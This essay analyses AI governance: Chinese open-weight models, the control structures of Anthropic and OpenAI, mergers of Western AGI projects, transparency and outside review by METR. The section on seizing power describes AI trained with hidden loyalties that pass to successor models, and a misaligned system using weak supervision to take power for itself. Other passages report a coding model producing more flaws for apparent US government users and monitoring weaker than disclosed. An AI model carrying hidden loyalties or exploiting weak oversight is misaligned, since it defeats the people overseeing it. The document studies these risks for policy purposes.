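*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) argues that the Chinese state has encouraged the country's leading companies to release their best models as open weights, whereas American companies mostly release only weaker models. Being behind is probably at least as important a reason. A company with the best model would be giving away its main product, but a company in third or tenth place can use free weights to win developers who would otherwise never try its model. Open weights also let foreign customers run the models on their own chips, which reassures those who don't want to send data to China and makes up for the chips that Chinese companies lack.

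Free weights can still be a commercial product. Under Kimi K3's licence, any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

American companies have readily adopted Chinese models. The Decoder notes that the coding company Cursor built its own model on Chinese weights, which made it much cheaper than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb and DoorDash also used Chinese models, according to The Record. They found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and performed well. The chairs consider this reliance a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to bar the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

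The evidence that Chinese models pose a security risk is mixed. In Booz Allen's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130% more security flaws when the user claimed to work for the US government than when the user gave no affiliation. But Kimi K2.5 had the fewest flaws of any model tested, including Claude, and Booz Allen found no proof of deliberate sabotage. Companies often have little other evidence. Microsoft, which hosts Chinese open-weight models, says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated them, according to Just Security.

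### Country, company or position in the race

These differences don't all have the same cause, so some would probably disappear if a Chinese company took the lead. The company would have less reason to give away its best model, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are already starting to keep their best models closed. The political limits would almost certainly stay, because the CAC would have the same power over the company and more people would use its model.

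Safety is harder to predict. A Chinese developer in the lead would have more money for safeguards and more to lose from a scandal, but the low safety grades of Meta and xAI show that wealth doesn't guarantee careful work. No study has compared Chinese and American developers with the same budget, capability and release policy, so no one knows how much of the safety gap is due to country. The spread in grades among American companies suggests that management matters a great deal.

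Tests of chatbots also don't show how either government would use a much more powerful system. Chinese models' refusals do suggest that Beijing can get several competing companies to build its political limits into their products. Washington has shown that it can shut a model down, but American models are much less likely to refuse to help people organise against their own government.

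## Who has the final say over the leading project

The US government's order against Fable 5 showed that a government can stop a developer based in its country. But governments don't intervene in most decisions about a leading model. Someone inside the company decides whether to start a training run, delay a release or keep a system for internal use, and whoever has final control can overrule that decision. Possible governance arrangements differ in who can order a halt, who can remove a leader who refuses, and what is sacrificed when stopping becomes expensive.

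| Final control | Who can order a halt | Who can remove the leader | What fails under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders with most of the votes | The founders | Only the founders | Nobody can make them listen |
| Ordinary shareholders | The board | Shareholders, through the board | A halt costs the owners money |
| A trust or non-profit | Usually the directors it appoints | Usually the same directors | Staff and investors threaten to leave |
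| One government | Its head, or an agency | Voters, a legislature or a ruling party | The state wants the system for itself |
| Several governments | Whoever the treaty names | A council of members | The host country can seize the data centres |

Real companies mix these forms. Founders often keep most of the votes when they sell shares to the public, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Meta. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic also has a much rarer feature, a trust that chooses most of its directors.

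### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to weigh shareholders' returns against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed in November, describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of Anthropic's two shares with special voting rights. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company, four of which were filled in late October. Its share lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The other share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else shareholders decide, including who gets the remaining board seats. Public shareholders divide the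 other 49.9%, however much stock Anthropic issues. The founders can therefore keep control of these votes even after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use their shared 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei can't use it alone, though any four founders can on most matters. If the founders can't form a majority, their votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, so the public shareholders in effect decide.

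The founders start to lose this power once the number still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the company takes the share back without payment after another 450 days. Before then, if only three founders remained, two of them could decide most shareholder votes. Once the share is gone, the trust will still choose most of the directors and ordinary shareholders will elect the rest. The board will also switch to staggered three-year terms, an old defence against takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains.

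If the trustees wanted to halt a training run and Amodei refused, they couldn't order the halt or dismiss him themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust acts only through the board. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or appoint new ones willing to replace him. The halt would then depend on the staff obeying his successor. The founders' 50.1% doesn't let them choose those directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it has final control only as long as those two groups don't unite against it.

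An empty board seat can also affect who has the final say. In early October the trust was entitled to fill four of the seven seats but had filled only three. The chief executive, Amodei, broke ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, who included Amodei, he would have decided the outcome.

The trustees choose their own successors. In October they were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. In 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* listed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano among the trust's members. Trustees without a background in alignment research would probably need Anthropic's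 staff or outside experts to tell them whether a training run was dangerous.

Companies can put commercial pressure on Anthropic without having votes. Amazon and Google own non-voting shares, but they also sell it computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a long halt could leave it without the revenue to pay for them. On his reading of the filing, Anthropic plans to have AI systems improve themselves and expects to lose to its rivals otherwise, so a trust that halted this work would put the business at risk.

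### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

In 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI had more direct power than Anthropic's trust. It had no duty to increase shareholders' profits and could dismiss the chief executive itself. That November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, who held valuable equity, then campaigned for his return. Five days after his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

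OpenAI's board had the legal authority to fire Sam Altman. But nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them and already supplied OpenAI's computing power. If the directors had kept to their decision, the company might have been left with hardly any researchers.

That doesn't prove every board would fail. The directors gave the public almost no explanation, and the interim chief executive they appointed soon supported Altman's return. They may also have lacked information. Former directors later testified that Altman had misled them (Fortune, 2026). A board that could show its staff clear evidence of danger and had the government's support might have kept enough of them to carry on.

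In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit above it became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation got about 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft, but it controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove directors. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop a model's release. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

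These powers are strong on paper, but the two boards overlapped almost completely when the structure took effect. Altman sat on both, and only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. If the company's board made a mistake, nearly the same people would have had to correct it as members of the Foundation's board.

Fortune, drawing on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counts only three companies that have ever given a "mission guardian" the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fried argues that OpenAI's restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000, and the board later sued Unilever. Three companies are too few to give a failure rate, but in the two cases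 that went wrong, OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's, the guardian had legal rights while someone else controlled the money and the jobs.

During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients and investors that the same thing couldn't happen there. He had a point, since Anthropic's trust can't suddenly fire the chief executive, but that limit would also make it harder for the trust to stop a chief executive.

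### How a small group could seize power with AI

OpenAI's employees were able to make the board reverse its 2023 firing of Sam Altman because the company couldn't run without them. A coup also needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could replace these people, which would let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country.

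The simplest method is to build AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A head of state could insist that the robots replacing soldiers obey the head of state rather than the law, perhaps arguing that a clear chain of command is safer.

An AI system with *hidden loyalties* appears to obey the law but secretly serves someone else. A senior person at a developer could train a model to have such a loyalty, and the model could pass it on if it helped build its successors. Governments and armies might buy and deploy the systems for years before anyone used them in a coup.

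A few people with *exclusive access* to the most capable AI could have millions of copies working on hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy while everyone else had much weaker systems. They wouldn't need to tamper with the model. The plotters could be company executives, government officials or both.

All of this becomes easier if the developer has a large lead. Armed forces will want to buy from whoever has by far the best systems, and then no other company's robots could resist a disloyal fleet. Auditors searching for a hidden loyalty would have to use much weaker tools to examine a very capable model, and few outsiders would understand how it worked. The lead also determines how long exclusive access lasts, and a developer that is far ahead can keep its best models to itself because it doesn't have to sell them to stay ahead.

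Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone do so. They say military AI should follow the law, and armies should buy from several suppliers so that no small group controls most of their systems. They want auditors to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, and security strong enough to stop the developer's own executives from tampering with training. Their main check on exclusive access is to give several independent bodies, including other branches of government, the use of comparable AI. They also want developers to disclose more about what their systems can do.

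Some of these checks conflict. Giving more people access to a model makes exclusive control harder but theft and misuse easier. Keeping a project secret protects it from foreign spies but leaves fewer people who could notice a hidden loyalty. Shareholder votes are little help, since someone who secretly alters a model's training doesn't need a majority. A board can help only if it orders audits and the auditors don't depend on the people they are checking.

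A coup attempt would also raise the risk of humans losing control of AI. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with weapons and institutions, and couldn't easily bring in other people to supervise those systems. A misaligned system could use this access and the weak supervision to take power for itself.

### One Western project or several

A government could also end the competition between companies by merging them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compared a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with several separate ones.

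A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, though teams inside the project might still compete. The gain in safety would depend on how well governments could otherwise regulate separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, since it gives companies reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

A merger could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China could respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to stop the project at the crucial moment, even with a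 longer lead.

Forethought considered it quite feasible to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western companies. So far the United States has done little to support that view beyond the voluntary White House Accord. Gan's model suggests that fewer competitors could greatly lower the risk, but it leaves out a foreign rival's response to a merger, which is central to Forethought's doubts.

A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would also be a more valuable target, and rivals might attack it earlier and harder. Even so, theft could be less likely with one project than with several. Suppose spies have a 40% chance of stealing a model from one well-guarded project, but only a 20% chance against each of three because they have to divide their efforts. If the attempts are independent, they have a 49% chance of stealing at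 least one model from the three. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which is highly capable and would have the most reason to steal them.

Having a single Western project would clearly concentrate power, though it's uncertain by how much. No other Western project would have the expertise to expose its abuses, or compete with it to sell advanced AI to everyone else. The project would also work more closely with the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. Its founders could write in protections, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or banning it from political lobbying. But a powerful monopoly can change its own policies without the risk of losing customers to a competitor.

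Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, but it is very uncertain. It expects the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter more than whether the projects merge. Its guess depends on putting the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. If a merger halved an 8% risk, it would reduce the risk by four percentage points, which a modest increase in the risk of dictatorship could cancel out. Halving a 50% risk would reduce it by 25 points, and many people would accept much more concentration of power for that.

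Forethought disagrees that a merger is inevitable, which is why some supporters say governments should plan a good version now. It argues that two projects can each cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, and that governments can get what they need through contracts without owning a project.

There are also options in between. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train much more capable systems. Forethought also suggests making the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. This would cap the leading company's lead and make exclusive access less dangerous, but it would leave a careful leader less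 time to spend on safety.

### The urn objection

Critics of having several projects argue that each one is another chance for disaster, even if none of them is racing. They compare building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some catastrophic balls. If each of n projects has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, then

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the total risk is 5% with one project, 10% with two, 14% with three and 26% with six. The argument assumes that a well-behaved AI built a few months earlier couldn't reliably protect people from a misaligned one, because destroying is easier than defending.

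The formula overstates the danger if the projects are likely to fail in the same way. Leading developers use similar methods, and if a flaw in those methods would ruin either every project or none, six projects are no riskier than one. A single project also takes the risk more than once, since it will train many systems. Its advantage is that one decision can stop all training after a warning sign, while separate companies each have to decide to stop.

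A body that licensed dangerous training runs could make that decision for every company. Some people who accept the urn objection would call this centralisation too, but it concentrates power much less. The body could stop a company from building a system, but it wouldn't have the system to use itself.

More projects also mean more attempts at solving alignment. If three projects each have an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable method, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. The others benefit only if the successful project shares its method, and it might refuse to for commercial reasons. Developers can also learn from one another's failures, as Amodei did from OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

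Once a single failure could be irreversible, learning from failures no longer works and the urn objection becomes much more serious. It still doesn't make a strong case for having only one project. In the example where each project carries a 5% risk, going from six projects to two lowers the total risk by 17 percentage points. Going from two to one lowers it by another five, but also removes the last competitor able to check the leader. A small number of projects under a common rule would achieve most of the reduction in risk.

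### Projects owned by several governments

A multinational project could reduce the number of separate projects without giving one president or chief executive control of the result. The usual precedents are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

Twelve countries founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, and contributions depend largely on national income. CERN shows that governments can pay for and run expensive research together for decades. But its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and a particle accelerator doesn't give anyone power over other countries. An AI project would have to guard its models from thieves, and its members would know that those models could be useful in a war.

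Intelsat is a closer comparison, because satellites were commercially valuable and the United States was well ahead. The United States still agreed to share control. Under the 1964 agreement, votes depended on investment. The American member, a company called Comsat, started with 61% of the votes and managed the system, but important decisions also needed support from members with at least another 12.5%. Other countries accepted this partly because they needed American rockets to launch the satellites. The United States later agreed to give up its majority, under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 and capped any member's voting share at 40%.

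But the United States kept its own military satellites outside the system, so Intelsat doesn't show that the country would share a technology that might bring a decisive strategic advantage. Intelsat also didn't unite the main rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped set up a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

Neither Intelsat nor CERN ever had to shut down its main work in an emergency against the wishes of its most powerful member. If an AI project used Intelsat's original voting shares, the United States could block a shutdown. Under CERN's equal votes, smaller countries could order one, but the country hosting the data centres might ignore them and keep the system running. Members could appoint and remove the project's director under either set of rules, but that would give them little control if the host government took over the site. The voting rules would therefore work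 only if the members had also divided the hardware or the keys among themselves.

Setting up such a project could also take longer than any current lead would last. Nearly five years passed between the first public proposal for CERN and its founding, and Intelsat's first agreement came two years after the American law that created Comsat. Unless developers slowed down during the negotiations, they could finish building the most dangerous systems before the governments had agreed on how to vote. A joint body whose only role was to approve large training runs would be quicker to create, since it wouldn't need to merge companies or build its own data centres.

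## What transparency about the leader's work does

Final control depends on transparency, because a board, a regulator or a council of governments can stop a dangerous training run only if it knows about the run. But showing outsiders more isn't always safer, because the details a regulator uses to check a model may also let a rival copy it.

### Four things a leader can disclose

A developer can disclose its capability level (what its best systems can do, including unreleased ones). It can also disclose its methods, or go further and share a model's weights. It can disclose safety evidence, such as test results, accidents and known faults, and its decisions, including what it plans to train and what would make it stop.

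| What outsiders see | Rivals | Regulators | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Learn how close the race is | Know when to step in | Can prepare for what is coming |
| Methods and weights | Catch up | Can look for hidden loyalties in the training | Can build on the work, given enough chips |
| Safety evidence | Can copy precautions and avoid known faults | Can judge whether a system is safe enough to run | Can have independent experts look for mistakes |
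| Decisions | Can see whether the leader is really slowing down | Can hold the leader to its promises | Can object before the work is finished |

The effects of transparency depend as much on who receives the information as on what is disclosed. If a developer shows an unreleased model to a regulator in confidence, its rivals learn nothing, but the public cannot check the regulator's judgement.

Disclosure about capability also has to be believable. A leader might exaggerate its lead to discourage rivals or impress investors, or understate it to avoid regulation and sabotage. Even when disclosure is honest, knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous.

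### Bostrom's case for partial openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) asked which kinds of openness would benefit the world in the long run. He judged each kind by its effect on two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good.

Bostrom's main worry is that open methods shrink the leader's margin for safety. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Bostrom imagines a safeguard that takes six months to design, build and test once the rest of the system works. As in Aschenbrenner's safety-margin argument, a leader can add the safeguard and stay in front only if its lead is longer than six months. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one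 will go ahead without the safeguard.

Some safeguards also make a system worse at its job. A safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A leader with a long lead could put up with that until researchers found something better, but a leader in a close race probably couldn't.

On the other hand, open methods make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom doubts that having many developers would also keep the AI systems themselves in check, because systems built from the same published design could all have the same flaw.

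Nor do open methods always favour the same people. In a simple model that Bostrom uses, advanced AI needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. The chance that n researchers working together for y years find all of them is

P(success) = (1 − e^(−rny))^k

Suppose r is 0.1 and the work lasts one year. A lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding a given idea, and a group of ten has a 63% chance. If three ideas are needed and everyone works in secret, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, it is only about seven times as likely. Openness helps small groups in this case, but if chips are scarcer than ideas, it helps whoever has the most chips. The present looks closer to the case where chips are scarcer, given how much the chip shortage holds back Chinese developers.

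Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get less objective feedback on safety than on capability, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily, and outside criticism should help safety work most. He also generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, since a rival that expects to share in the benefits has less reason to hurry. Openness about capability helps society prepare and helps a government see when to take over a project, but it could intensify the race.

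Bostrom's view of sharing methods depends on timing. Research published long before the most dangerous systems exist would probably have spread anyway, so a developer could start open and become secretive later. But a developer that can stop sharing at any time hasn't committed to sharing anything. In 2024, OpenAI said little about how it had made o1, though Bostrom had described openness as built into its brand.

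### What happens if every lab publishes everything

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about methods. In his model, labs race because arriving early helps them win the prize, and because each considers only its own share of the danger they all face. If every lab published every capability finding at once, both reasons would disappear.

1. No lab can get ahead. All the labs work from one shared frontier, so a discovery by one moves them all forward equally. Each of three labs then wins the prize a third of the time, however hard it works.
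2. Each lab takes the whole danger into account. The shared frontier moves with the labs' average research effort, so one lab's extra research has only one Nth of its usual effect. It brings the common arrival date forward by τ/N months and adds H′/N to the shared hazard, where τ and H′ are the effects if all N labs did the same. The lab stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the value of the time saved at the discount rate r:

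H′/N = r × τ/N, so V = H′/τ = r

Here V is again the value of a month, and the condition is the same as under a common rule. Removing the prize for speed while keeping research secret would achieve less. A lab would still add only H′/N to the hazard but would save itself the full τ months, so it would stop at V = Nr. With three labs, 0.33% of computing power would then go to capability research, takeoff would last 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. Complete publication would halve that chance to 6%, the same as under a common rule.

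Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short of this ideal. Labs publish late, which gives them a temporary head start. With his figures, a lab that arrived six months before two level rivals would win the prize 44% of the time instead of 33%. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

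### Why Bostrom and Gan disagree

In Bostrom's scenario, a careless developer uses the shared methods, skips the safeguard and finishes first. No lab can do this in Gan's model, because every lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety and any discovery immediately reaches the others.

The labs in Gan's model also fear a catastrophe equally. Suppose instead that one of the three ignores the danger and puts half its computing power into capability research, while the other two put in none. The average share is about 17%, and Gan's results for nearby levels imply a chance of catastrophe between 53% and 66%. The two careful labs can't stop the third, and its discoveries also advance their AI.

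Bostrom and Gan also start from different situations. Bostrom considers a leader with a margin to lose, while Gan's labs start level, so publication can't erode a lead. What developers publish today is closer to Bostrom's case. When they publish a paper months late, or release a model without its training methods, they help followers catch up, but a developer still gains from making the next discovery in secret. Gan's result would apply only if publication were complete, immediate and universal, and hostile governments may find that no easier to agree on than a speed limit.

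### Four plans for opening up AI research

The AI Futures Project would combine the two. Its *AI 2040* describes four arrangements for research after the United States and China have agreed to control dangerous AI development. In all four, each government can see enough of the other's computing power to check for cheating without relying on trust.

| Arrangement | What outsiders get | New frontier models? | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
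|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training records, but not the weights | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Use of finished models, with researchers confined to the site | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | No research to disclose, because large-scale AI research is banned | No | None, because there is no new progress |

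The leak estimates are very rough, and the planners say they aren't security experts. Under filtered transparency, most leaks would come from researchers who leave the site remembering algorithms. Algorithmic security stops this by keeping researchers and auditors inside, but the public then has to trust a small group it can't question.

The planners prefer total research transparency. Companies would train models in monitored data centres, separate from the ones that serve customers. Anyone could buy computing time there, run experiments on unfinished models and ask an AI system to search the records. The weights would stay in a database that no human could read. Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte a second, and a copy of everything that left would be public. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection could remove a one-terabyte model in under 12 days, so the limit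 is weak protection unless someone notices the theft early.

Their main argument is that governments would make better decisions. Currently, officials who want advice from people with the latest information have to ask employees of the companies they regulate. With open records, academics and rival companies could find mistakes in a company's case that its model was safe. Training a hidden loyalty into a model would also be much harder if outsiders could follow every step.

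Their argument about incentives resembles Gan's. Many researchers value being able to read a model's written reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore designs that would make the reasoning unreadable, in case a competitor does so first. If competitors immediately got access to any successful design, the company would gain little from finding one.

Transparency would also give anyone running a secret project about two-thirds of new algorithmic progress. The planners accept this drawback because they worry more about bad regulation, and because the agreement would limit how many new algorithms anyone developed. They also expect resistance from leading companies and much of the US government, and they warn that a company that couldn't keep its safety test results private might avoid tests that could embarrass it.

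All of this depends on a deal that *AI 2040* describes as unlikely. Without the deal, publishing the leader's methods would help projects that nobody inspects and leave the leader less time to spend on safety.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Current laws require much less. California's safety law, SB 53, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a leader may keep its most capable systems internal for months.

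The law mostly covers safety evidence and lets developers keep their methods secret. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed. The state can keep the incident reports and internal-risk summaries confidential. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also relies mainly on confidential disclosure. It is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where needed to deal with serious risks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

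A company can meet a disclosure rule without promising much. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a weaker companion to its main safety policy, places no binding limits on the company's internal use of its models. Publishing such a framework at least lets critics see what is missing.

### What companies disclose by choice

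Voluntary disclosure has become less complete. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a Stanford-led scorecard, gave companies an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. They disclosed least about subjects such as training data and computing power. Stanford University (2025) divides the 13 companies into three groups, which scored around 75, 35 and 15.

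Part of the fall comes from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. It also graded DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. But some previously graded companies also did much worse. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, which concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company cares about transparency, not on industry-wide incentives.

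The index is a poor guide to whether a leader's transparency makes the world safer, because it adds up disclosures that have different effects. A company gets credit for describing its training data and for describing how it reduces risks, but Bostrom's argument suggests that near the frontier, describing training data could help rivals more than it helps safety. IBM, which isn't among the leading frontier developers, scored highest.

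### What METR saw and the public didn't

Outside reviewers can see evidence that a company won't publish. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

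Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes eight claims about the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, including that safeguards such as monitoring how its staff and AI systems use the models would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too much confidence in one of the main safeguards.

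In November, METR published two more studies, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

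The public and private versions of the August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said the speedup had not yet reached a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was close to Anthropic's best guess but left out how near that guess was to two.

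The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive.

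McCandlish's safety argument is the same as Bostrom's, and it may well be right. It also shows that the four kinds of transparency are hard to treat separately. Evidence of how fast a developer is progressing can reveal how it makes that progress, so a company can't always publish its rate of progress and keep its methods secret. A company can get around this by using a reviewer whom the public has good reason to trust.

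Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes donations but no payment for its reviews, though companies give it free use of their models.

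METR's criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but let METR publish it without redactions. If a company used such a veto, outsiders might never know the review existed. The November terms were better in one respect, because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

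### The government's own secrecy

The White House Accord will bring in more outside auditors, but Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find. The US government's framework for early access to models is also secret.

De Mooy wants the thresholds for review made public. Without them, nobody outside the process can tell whether the government is holding back a dangerous model or favouring one company over another. Keeping the tests themselves secret is easy to defend, because published questions about nuclear weapons could help someone build one and developers could train their models to pass. Neither reason justifies hiding the thresholds.

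## What control by scientists would change

Boards and regulators mostly rely on researchers to tell them what a model can do. Some people would go further and adopt *control by scientists*, in which researchers, rather than owners, officials or commercial managers, have the final say on whether a developer builds or releases a system.

Scientists could control AI companies in three ways. They can found and run a company, as Dario Amodei has with Anthropic and Demis Hassabis with Google DeepMind. They can hold a veto inside a company that someone else runs, such as the power to block a training run before it starts. Or an independent scientific body can decide for every company, if a government makes its decisions legally binding. A scientist who owns part of the company has the same reasons as any other owner to continue a project. A scientist with only a veto can stop a project but may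 lose their job for doing so. An independent body has no product to sell, but it depends on the companies for information.

### Reasons for and against

Researchers often see a danger first. They can judge technical evidence that a minister or investor would have to take on trust. They also belong to an international profession with shared standards, which could help American and Chinese developers agree on what counts as dangerous.

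On the other hand, nobody elected the scientists. Whether a cure for cancer is worth a 1% risk of catastrophe is a question of values, and a computer scientist has no special authority on it. Researchers are also attached to their own work, and those at AI companies often own shares in their employer.

Scientists also disagree about the risks, so much depends on how they vote. Suppose a panel has nine scientists, and each correctly judges whether a system is safe 70% of the time, independently of the others.

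| Rule | Safe systems blocked | Dangerous systems allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one scientist can block | 96% | 0.002% |
| A majority decides | 10% | 10% |

If any member could veto a system, the panel would block nearly all of them, while a majority vote would let through one in ten dangerous systems. These estimates assume more independence than real scientists have. If all nine members trust the same faulty test, the panel will judge no better than one person would.

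### The atomic scientists in 1945

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known case of scientists trying to influence the use of their own work. In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory urged the US government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They didn't claim authority over national policy, but felt obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind.

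They thought other countries might need three or four years to make up the lead the United States had then, and eight to ten to draw level if it kept working hard. They argued that secrecy couldn't protect the lead for more than a few years, so safety would have to come from an international agreement. A surprise attack, they warned, would make other countries less willing to trust the United States. They proposed instead showing the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was impossible, they argued, it might be better to delay even a demonstration, because rivals would start racing in earnest once they knew the bomb worked. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own bomb in 1949, about when they had expected.

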